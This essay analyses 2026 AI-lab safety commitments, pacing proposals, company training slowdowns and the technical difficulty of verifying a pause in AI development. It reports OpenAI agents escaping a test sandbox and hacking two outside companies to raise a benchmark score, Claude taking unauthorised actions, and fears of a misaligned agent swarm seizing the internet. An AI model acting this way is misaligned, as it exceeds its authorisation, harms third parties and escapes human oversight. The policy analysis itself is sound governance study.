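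Anthropic hires an outside firm about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. In a separate review, outside experts examine the Risk Reports the company publishes every three to six months, and may publicly dispute its reasoning, its estimate of the risk and its redactions. This second review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report both covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the conclusions.

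Reviewers cannot order a pause. They also might not examine the conditions about competitors, because Anthropic has to compare itself with competitors in a Risk Report only when it uses their conduct to justify going ahead. Employees are another check, since at least 200 of them must receive the unredacted reports and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It attributed the change to the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

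### Whether any clause has come into force

Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the highly capable threshold became an open question in the autumn of 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's August Risk Report with access to a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

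Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold was a close call. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had apparently crossed it (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

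Anthropic itself determined that it had met the threshold. It told investors so on 10 November, after warning them earlier that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded that this model had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

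The policy has a gap because its clauses about competitors apply to a highly capable *model*, while Anthropic can meet the second test through a trend across several models, including ones that do not exist yet. The filing does not identify the future models or give a date, so it is unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, as the lead clause requires.

Even if it will, the other condition in the lead clause is almost certainly not met. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If Anthropic believes this, it can hardly have clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model. The matching clause would apply if Anthropic had strong evidence that every such rival can contain the risk, but it has announced none. Anthropic may already have copied a competitor's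 safeguard under the upleveling clause, but there would be no public record of this.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, says that Anthropic had activated part of the policy by the eve of its listing on 19 November. This probably refers to the company's own plans for the threshold, such as closer monitoring of its development work, which do not depend on competitors. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November. According to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), its stated reason was that safety and security measures needed to keep up with the pace of development, not that a competitor had met a condition.

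METR's work is the closest parallel in AI to the Australian Climate Change Authority's review. But METR assessed only how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, not whether competitors were close behind or well protected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but it means other companies cannot check whether a condition in Anthropic's promise holds.

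### Clauses that allow weaker safeguards

Anthropic's matching clause would raise its safeguards if competitors were careful. Other developers have adopted clauses that could lower theirs if competitors were not.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

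The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific. It recommends some measures to the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. It warns that whether Google DeepMind adopts these measures may depend on whether others do, but it does not set a test for deciding when too few developers have adopted them.

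OpenAI's clause is the clearer of the two, and violations would be easier to detect, because the company has promised to say publicly when it uses the clause. The clause also limits how far standards could fall in one step. But if several companies had the same clause, each could set its standards slightly above those of the least careful developer, and the requirement not to increase overall risk would become easier to meet as that risk rose.

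Anthropic's policy still allows the same kind of reasoning, though not in a separate clause. Anthropic may go ahead with a risky model partly because other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, as long as it admits that the industry-wide risk is high, compares its safeguards with competitors' and reports what it has done to press for regulation. The Board and the Trust would also have to approve the decision. These requirements are stricter about process than OpenAI's, but the policy does not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards better than everyone else's.

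A company with a clause like OpenAI's starts from a high standard and needs a reason to lower it, whereas Appendix A gives Anthropic no duty to delay until there is evidence to trigger one. Often nobody knows what competitors are doing, and then OpenAI's original safeguards stay in place while Anthropic's extra obligations do not begin. Making a condition an exception to a promise is therefore safer than making it the trigger for one, at least when information about competitors is poor.

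### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics of version 3.0 object mainly that people had trusted the earlier policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, someone may have taken a job at Anthropic because it had promised to pause, or argued against strict laws because the leading companies had bound themselves.

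The company's reason for the change was also not new. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and knew they had not agreed to stop when it did. Canada's complaint that the Kyoto Protocol left out the United States and China was weak for the same reason. A promise to pause regardless of what others do is valuable mainly because it still applies when they continue.

The defence is that withdrawing the promise before it came due was honest, because other people plan around a promise, and one that nobody would keep is worse than none. A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor. The policy is also candid in some respects. It lists the measures that Anthropic thinks the industry needs but will not guarantee by itself, and it commits the company to admitting when its models pose a significant risk.

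The prospectus gives this defence some support. On Mowshowitz's reading of it, Anthropic's business depends on using AI to speed up its own research. If that is right, an unconditional promise to stop at that point would have required the company to abandon its main plan while its rivals pursued theirs. Many companies would have broken such a promise or reinterpreted it to avoid stopping.

But this supports only the claim that Anthropic would not have kept its word, which is also what the critics fear. Being candid about a commitment does not compensate people who acted on it. Anthropic also had less drastic options, such as keeping the duty to stop and adding a narrow exception, as OpenAI did, with a public announcement whenever it relied on the exception. Amodei still writes in an essay that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the policy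 contains no equivalent commitment.

Anthropic seems to have faced few consequences for the change beyond criticism. The policy is voluntary, and the company covers its legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate documents, so a court would probably have had nothing to enforce. Nine months after the change, Anthropic listed its shares. Anyone assessing Appendix A has to consider that the Board might rewrite it too if complying with a clause becomes expensive.

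Anthropic says the old promise influenced its work. It counts the pressure to have safeguards ready in time among the policy's successes, and it designed its new public safety goals to create the same pressure. By April 2026 it had met two of those goals, including the launch of its security research projects. However, these goals belong to the unconditional part of the policy, and there is no public example of Anthropic making a decision because of a condition in the lead or matching clause.

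The 2023 promise might soon have been tested. From March 2025, the old policy required safeguards for AI that dramatically accelerated AI development. The threshold for that requirement was similar, though not identical, to the one Anthropic said it had met in November 2026. Under version 2.2, the company would have had to show that those safeguards were ready before it trained or released the models it was expecting, or else stop. Version 3.4 required it to carry out its own safety plans but allowed it to continue development while it worked on them.

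## What AI company leaders promised in 2026 and what they did

Outsiders can at least compare some clauses in Anthropic's policy with events. Most of what AI leaders said in 2026 about slowing down came in interviews, essays and social media posts, and very little of it was a promise. Two companies slowed part of their work that year, but neither said it did so because a rival had met a condition.

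### An interview, a forecast and a letter

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in an interview that he would support a pause if every company and every country joined. That condition is clear but extremely demanding, since a single government could prevent it from being met. He offered only his support, which does not commit Google to pausing.

Anthropic set a narrower condition on 4 June, when it forecast that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also said it would "take actions" to help build the systems that a credible pause would need, but it did not specify them, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. On 3 June, OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had published a report arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules.

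On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

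A week after the disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed it. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

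The signatories of the July letter did not promise to do anything themselves. The May pledge for researchers would have required signers to stop work once enough colleagues had signed, whereas those who signed the July letter risked little more than possible embarrassment at work. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Thinking Machines chief scientist John Schulman, added that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

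Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested the regulatory climate might explain it. Anthropic had recently suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own. The government had therefore already slowed both companies' model releases without either having to trust the other.

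### One Saturday in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

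He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access that employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
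3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, but the other two steps depended on rivals and governments. Amodei also said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so even full agreement on his plan would not have produced a pause.

The other leaders responded the same day (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis said the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". None of the three posts included a quantity, a date or a condition.

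Altman went further on embedded evaluators, calling them a "great idea" and saying OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before working on safety. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which came between his two essays, advocated similar steps across the industry, but advocating outside evaluation does not commit a company to slowing down.

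On 4 September, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety had called on all the leading developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). The September endorsements fell short of this because they gave only general approval to one company's essay, and the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

Two months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knew what pacing meant or how anyone would carry it out. He thinks this vagueness lets opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters claim benefits that would never arrive. It also means that endorsing pacing commits a leader to almost nothing. Altman and Hassabis could agree with Amodei in September without having the same slowdown in mind, and no later decision to train or release a model would clearly contradict what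 they wrote.

### How few of the statements were promises

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would bar developers from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait on its own. The table sorts the year's statements by what each speaker committed to.

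| Statement | Condition | What the speaker undertook | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, interview | Every company and country joins | To support a pause | Support for an idea |
| Anthropic, June | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | "We expect" to slow or pause | Forecast |
| Employees' letter, July | None | Nothing; a request to the US government | Support for an idea |
| Amodei, September: evaluators | None | Access for outside evaluators | Unconditional promise |
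| Amodei, September: common limits | Coordination with rivals and governments | Nothing specific | Support for an idea |
| Altman, September: evaluators | None stated, but Anthropic had gone first | Access for outside evaluators | Promise to follow |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis on pacing | None | Nothing | Support for an idea |
| Amodei, November: 60 to 90 days | Congress passes a law | Nothing before then | Support for an idea |
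| Amodei, November: 14 days | None | A wait after each model that advances the frontier | Unconditional promise |

The table contains no conditional promise to slow down or pause. Anthropic's June forecast comes closest. The actual promises were much smaller than a pause, and each was either unconditional or followed a rival's promise.

In November Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is compatible with his company's June forecast if Anthropic has a slowdown in mind, or if the June condition also covers Chinese developers. But a rival who read both statements would have some reason to doubt that Anthropic would ever choose to pause.

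### Whether any two conditions fit together

Even if the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all meant what they said, each could keep waiting without acting inconsistently. Anthropic would slow down once OpenAI and Google had verifiably done so. OpenAI would want democratic governments to set the rules. Google DeepMind's Hassabis would want every country to join, including China. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar change of heart.

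A verified pause required by every government at once would meet all three leaders' conditions, but a smaller pause would not. For example, a pause by the American companies alone would meet Anthropic's condition (on one reading) but not Hassabis's.

In September, Amodei added that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects pull ahead. In his second essay, he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026). On his figures, American developers acting without China could gain at most one year of the "extra year or two" he hoped for, and possibly only six months.

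Two companies' statements matched only on embedded evaluators. Anthropic moved first without conditions, and OpenAI said it would follow within days. By late November Anthropic had started working with its evaluators. This is a small success for unconditional pledges, in line with the survey evidence on climate. But letting inspectors in does not give a rival the lead, so the example is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would copy a delay that let rivals gain ground.

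### What the companies slowed down

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work between July and November. Several of these slowdowns affected training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | Reason given |
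|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest deployment models | Two weeks | The July hacking incident and the results of tests on a new model |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | No end date announced | The same |
| Anthropic, by 1 September | Some training, and work on new product features | Reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
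| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Safety and security |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | A first step towards a speed limit |

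OpenAI's halt was partial, with smaller training runs and evaluations continuing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. The incident was only part of the reason for the halt. Tests had also suggested that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have "critical" hacking ability. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that by late September OpenAI had paused training for a second time since July, while it and others investigated tens of thousands of cases in which agents had done things nobody had asked for.

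Around the start of September, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and had its pretraining researchers work on safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) summed up both companies' position as "neither is stopping". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

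None of these slowdowns depended on what a competitor did. OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked outsiders, and Anthropic paused after its models took unauthorised actions. Amodei said the November delay came from a decision to hold the next model to a higher standard, not from an incident or a credible concern about one. A developer can respond to its own failures without knowing anything about its rivals, which may be why these slowdowns happened and the reciprocal ones did not.

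The six-week delay is the longest with a stated length, and Anthropic may extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair if the next company is three months behind, because the delay would then use up nearly half the lead. But Anthropic's researchers could keep developing better methods while pretraining was delayed, so the company probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

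Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic reassigned staff. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving its models to safety and security work, and that over 100 more, including several senior leaders, were moving in late November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Anthropic, arguing that this was more than a delay because the company was making several sacrifices together.

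### Fourteen days or ninety

The 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei wants Congress to require. It covers only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, and staff can presumably keep using older models for that research. Anthropic also appears to decide for itself which models "advance the frontier".

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new model makes research 20 per cent faster than the old one. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model would do 14 days' work instead of the equivalent of 16.8. With the new model, they would then make up the missing 2.8 days' work in a little over two days. On the same assumption, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set them back by 10 to 15 days. The delay would be longer if the new model were a bigger improvement.

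Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated the total wait under more generous assumptions and still found it far too short. If Anthropic could no longer control its AI after six more generations of models, and all progress stopped during each wait, the waits would add up to 84 days. Amodei had said that a year or two could make a real difference. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop unconditionally.

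The argument for the short wait is that it would matter more if development became much faster. When each generation takes several months, a two-week wait changes little. If AI systems could build their own successors in days, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Amodei makes roughly this argument when he says that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next. He calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. However, a company that had just discovered how to build a new generation every week would face great pressure to shorten the wait.

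Häggström infers from the essay that Amodei will not accept the longer wait without guarantees from OpenAI and other competitors. This is plausible, but Amodei framed the 60 to 90 days as a proposal for legislation, not as an offer to his rivals. Anthropic could have promised to wait 14 days whatever happened, and 60 days if OpenAI and Google also waited 60. This pledge would have been structured like the EU's 20 and 30 per cent targets, with a clear number in the condition, and other companies would have known what they could get by matching it.

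### Whether rivals followed

By 5 December, rivals had had only five days to respond to the 14-day wait, too few to judge whether they will copy it. Earlier events offer a little more evidence of whether companies follow each other. OpenAI announced its halt in August, and Anthropic paused some training about two weeks later. In September, Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. OpenAI's example may have made Anthropic's decision easier, but Anthropic also had its own incidents to deal with.

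The leading developers also kept releasing models after they endorsed pacing. OpenAI's Astra was still unreleased in August but was in public use by the autumn, and an updated version was available by mid-November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Constantin noted that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest leap in Gemini's abilities.

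These releases were consistent with the September statements, because nobody had promised to release fewer models and Amodei had said that technical progress would continue. The releases also don't prove that the companies ignored their own advice. A company might have released a model later than planned or held back a stronger one, and several of Anthropic's launches did slip. As with Indonesia's emissions forecast, judging this would require knowing what the companies would have done otherwise. Still, there was no visible slowdown by Christmas.

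### Anthropic's commercial interests

Anthropic called for the option of a pause in June. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the call came days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation approaching one trillion dollars. A company that warns its product may soon be powerful enough to threaten humanity is also telling investors how powerful the product is. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

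A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit whichever was ahead. As in the laboratory game on climate leadership, rivals might therefore discount anything Anthropic says about pausing together, even if Amodei is sincere.

Anthropic's unilateral steps are better evidence of its commitment to caution than its essays, because holding back a release loses sales and delaying a training run while rivals continue puts a lead at risk. The timing of its disclosure is harder to interpret. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed the pretraining delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. If Anthropic was using caution to sell shares, it would have done better to announce the delay before the sale, but it had a reason to wait if it thought the news would put off investors.

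Investors did not seem frightened by the essay. The shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The article also cited investor pressure as a constraint on how far AI companies could slow down. One morning's trading is poor evidence, since the price had moved around a lot since the listing. Still, the rise gives little support to the idea that shareholders would punish any delay, though they might react differently to a delay of six months.

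OpenAI's behaviour is also some evidence against the charge that slowing down was a sales pitch. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He may have had financial reasons as well, but outsiders can at least see that OpenAI gave something up by postponing the share sale.

### Regulation written by the regulated

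On the night of the September endorsements, David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. In a post quoted by Berkowitz, he wrote that if they refused, their statements would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that would protect them from competition. Berkowitz suggested a related motive, that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

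It was a reasonable test, and Anthropic has partly passed it. The company let evaluators in, delayed a training run and adopted a wait before any law required these things. Sacks could still ask why Anthropic is content with a 14-day wait until its competitors have to wait too, if safety requires the 60 days it wants to impose on everybody. Amodei would probably answer that Anthropic is in a race with those competitors. That answer is coherent, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a sincere company from one that mainly wants to restrict its rivals.

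The details of the proposed law are somewhat reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that companies that follow it should still be open to lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one weak national standard and protection from liability. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points but considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate and worries that its attempt to lead by example also encourages others to race.

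Karpf is more concerned with who has authority than with motives. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and thinks people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Amodei wants legislation, outside evaluators and an agency that can lengthen the waiting period, rather than companies deciding alone. OpenAI argued in June that governments must have the final word.

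Until a law passes, the companies set the rules. Anthropic chose the 14-day figure and can change it. It will also decide whether its security in January is good enough to start pretraining. Outside evaluators may make those decisions better informed, but neither essay gives them the power to stop Anthropic from starting a training run.

### Agreements between competitors

Competition law makes reciprocal promises harder for companies than for states. Governments are free to agree to limit their emissions, but companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Even a public offer to slow down if a competitor does might worry a company's lawyers. That could be one reason Anthropic wrote "we expect" in June and has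 not offered to wait longer if its rivals also wait.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one. Altman, too, said that OpenAI did not need an exemption before addressing safety.

Whether antitrust law is a real obstacle depends on what the companies want to agree on. They can share a technique for detecting misuse, or each admit the same evaluators, without restricting anyone's output. A pact to delay new models for 90 days would restrict output and keep better products from customers, so the companies have a stronger case for wanting legal protection before they agree to one. A statute that imposed the same delay on every developer would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement among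 themselves. Antitrust law doesn't explain why each company has done so little alone, since no competition law prevents a developer from deciding independently to wait 60 days.

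## Whether anyone could check that the others had paused

A developer that offers to pause if its rivals do has to find out whether they have. Governments that made similar offers about emissions could check on one another fairly easily, because burning fuel leaves records. A pause in AI research would be harder to check, because the research leaves much less evidence.

### How governments measure emissions

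Statisticians calculate most of a national emissions inventory by multiplying the quantity of each fuel the country burned by the carbon dioxide each tonne releases. A tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes, so a country that burned 10 million tonnes would report roughly 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from coal. Governments tax fuel and customs officers record it at the border, so a large false entry would contradict many other documents.

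The International Energy Agency and the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists, publish their own estimates of countries' emissions, though these rely partly on the same national statistics. Satellites provide a more independent check. They can detect large methane leaks and the plumes of some big power stations, but cannot yet measure most countries' total carbon dioxide emissions precisely.

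Errors in emissions figures can be large. Estimates of carbon dioxide from fuel are usually within about 5 per cent in countries with good statistics, but estimates for methane, farming and forests are much less accurate. In 2015 China raised its figures for past coal use by as much as 17 per cent for some years. Official inventories are also slow to appear. Developed countries' final figures for 2020 came out in spring 2022, more than 15 months after the year ended.

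These problems had little to do with why the offers for 2020 failed. The conditions mostly concerned other governments' promises, which anyone could read in a UN document. It was unclear what "comparable" meant, and better satellite data would not have settled that.

An AI pause would depend much more on measurement, because Anthropic's condition is that the other developers have actually stopped, not just promised to.

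### What a pause would have to stop

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to observe because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Research that doesn't require them could continue during a pause and would be much harder to detect.

Some of the work to be paused would consist of using existing models to design better ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for August 2026, when Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model do not cover this work. It also runs on the same kind of chips that serve customers, so an observer outside a data centre full of copies of Claude could not tell whether they were helping accountants or designing Claude's successor.

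Companies could at least report how much of their research AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures such as how researchers spend their time and how research spending divides between capital and labour. In March, they were still urging companies to start collecting these figures.

Researchers could also find better algorithms with very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind the models DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half of these innovations had needed less computing power than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer without big clusters would struggle to tell which of its discoveries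 were useful. Stopping large runs would therefore slow research on algorithms but not end it.

### Why a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo

The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, produced the June essay that contains the pause statement. The institute argued there that AI would be harder to police than earlier weapons because training runs are easy to conceal, their inputs have many ordinary uses, and a developer that cheated would gain a great deal. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, which is a fixed structure with one purpose, but a building used for training runs looks much the same whatever its chips are doing.

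The essay treats detecting a violation as a lower standard than verifying that everyone has complied, and suggests that even detection would be difficult. It cites the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that rivals can build a system for checking compliance, but adds that the infrastructure and trust took decades to develop and "we don't have that long".

Someone would also have to decide when a pause began and ended. Anthropic raised that question in June but did not answer it. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, partly answers it. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The end date is fixed, but someone would still have to decide whether the models had reached expert level. Anthropic's trouble defining its own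 threshold suggests that developers would disagree about this.

Scher assumes that a technical body staffed by some of the participating governments would do the checking, but regards its design as a political question. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, deliberately leave out who would run the system, what would trigger a response to a violation and how the parties would resolve disputes. These questions caused the most trouble for the climate offers, and the technical proposals address them least.

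### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could enter every new chip in a registry and follow it to a data centre.

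A registry would be less useful for chips that companies have already bought. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in, and Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the chips, although a more determined search would find more.

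Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. If the round trip through fibre-optic cable takes a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most about 100 kilometres away. The main weakness is that each chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Nvidia is introducing a system of this kind. The company will require cloud companies outside the United States to run its location software and plans to send inspectors to their sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) puts the tool's coverage at 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of Epoch's world total. Nvidia has set no start date,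 and the article cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Nvidia Adds AI Chip Tracking, Security Chiefs Ahead of Huang's Hearings* (2026), Nvidia added the tracking because members of Congress suspected that its best chips were reaching China. Locating a chip to within 20 miles is usually enough to tell which country it is in, but does not reveal what it is computing. Chinese officials would also be unlikely to accept an American company's software as proof that American developers had paused. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues, gives tracking through chips' built-in software only a supplementary role.

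### How small a hidden data centre could be

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by detecting their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough to run 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

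Whether 10,000 undetected chips would be too many depends on what the agreement forbids. The 2025 draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The times in the table assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| Hidden site | Appearance from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
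|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container | About ten months | About 800 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | About a month | About 80 years |
| 10,000 | Large and unusual cooling plant | Three days | Eight years |
| 100,000 | Very hard to conceal | Seven hours | About ten months |

To break the looser limit, a violator would need a site that satellites should find, but it could break the strict limit within a month from a building that looks like a hotel. The draft treaty therefore requires monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, though no satellite could find one that small.

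The looser limit therefore looks much easier to verify, though it also allows more dangerous work. Better algorithms would let a hidden site achieve more with the same number of operations. A cheat could also train an existing model further, for which the draft treaty sets a limit ten times lower, or might split the work across several small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a determined government hiding as many as 100,000 chips.

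### Looking inside the data centres

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Permanent outside inspection has a precedent in the United States, where nuclear regulators have kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

Governments may refuse to let inspectors in. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead. The paper therefore recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters and protecting trade secrets. Even an agreed right of inspection may go unused. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand a short-notice inspection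 of any site in another member state, but none has done so.

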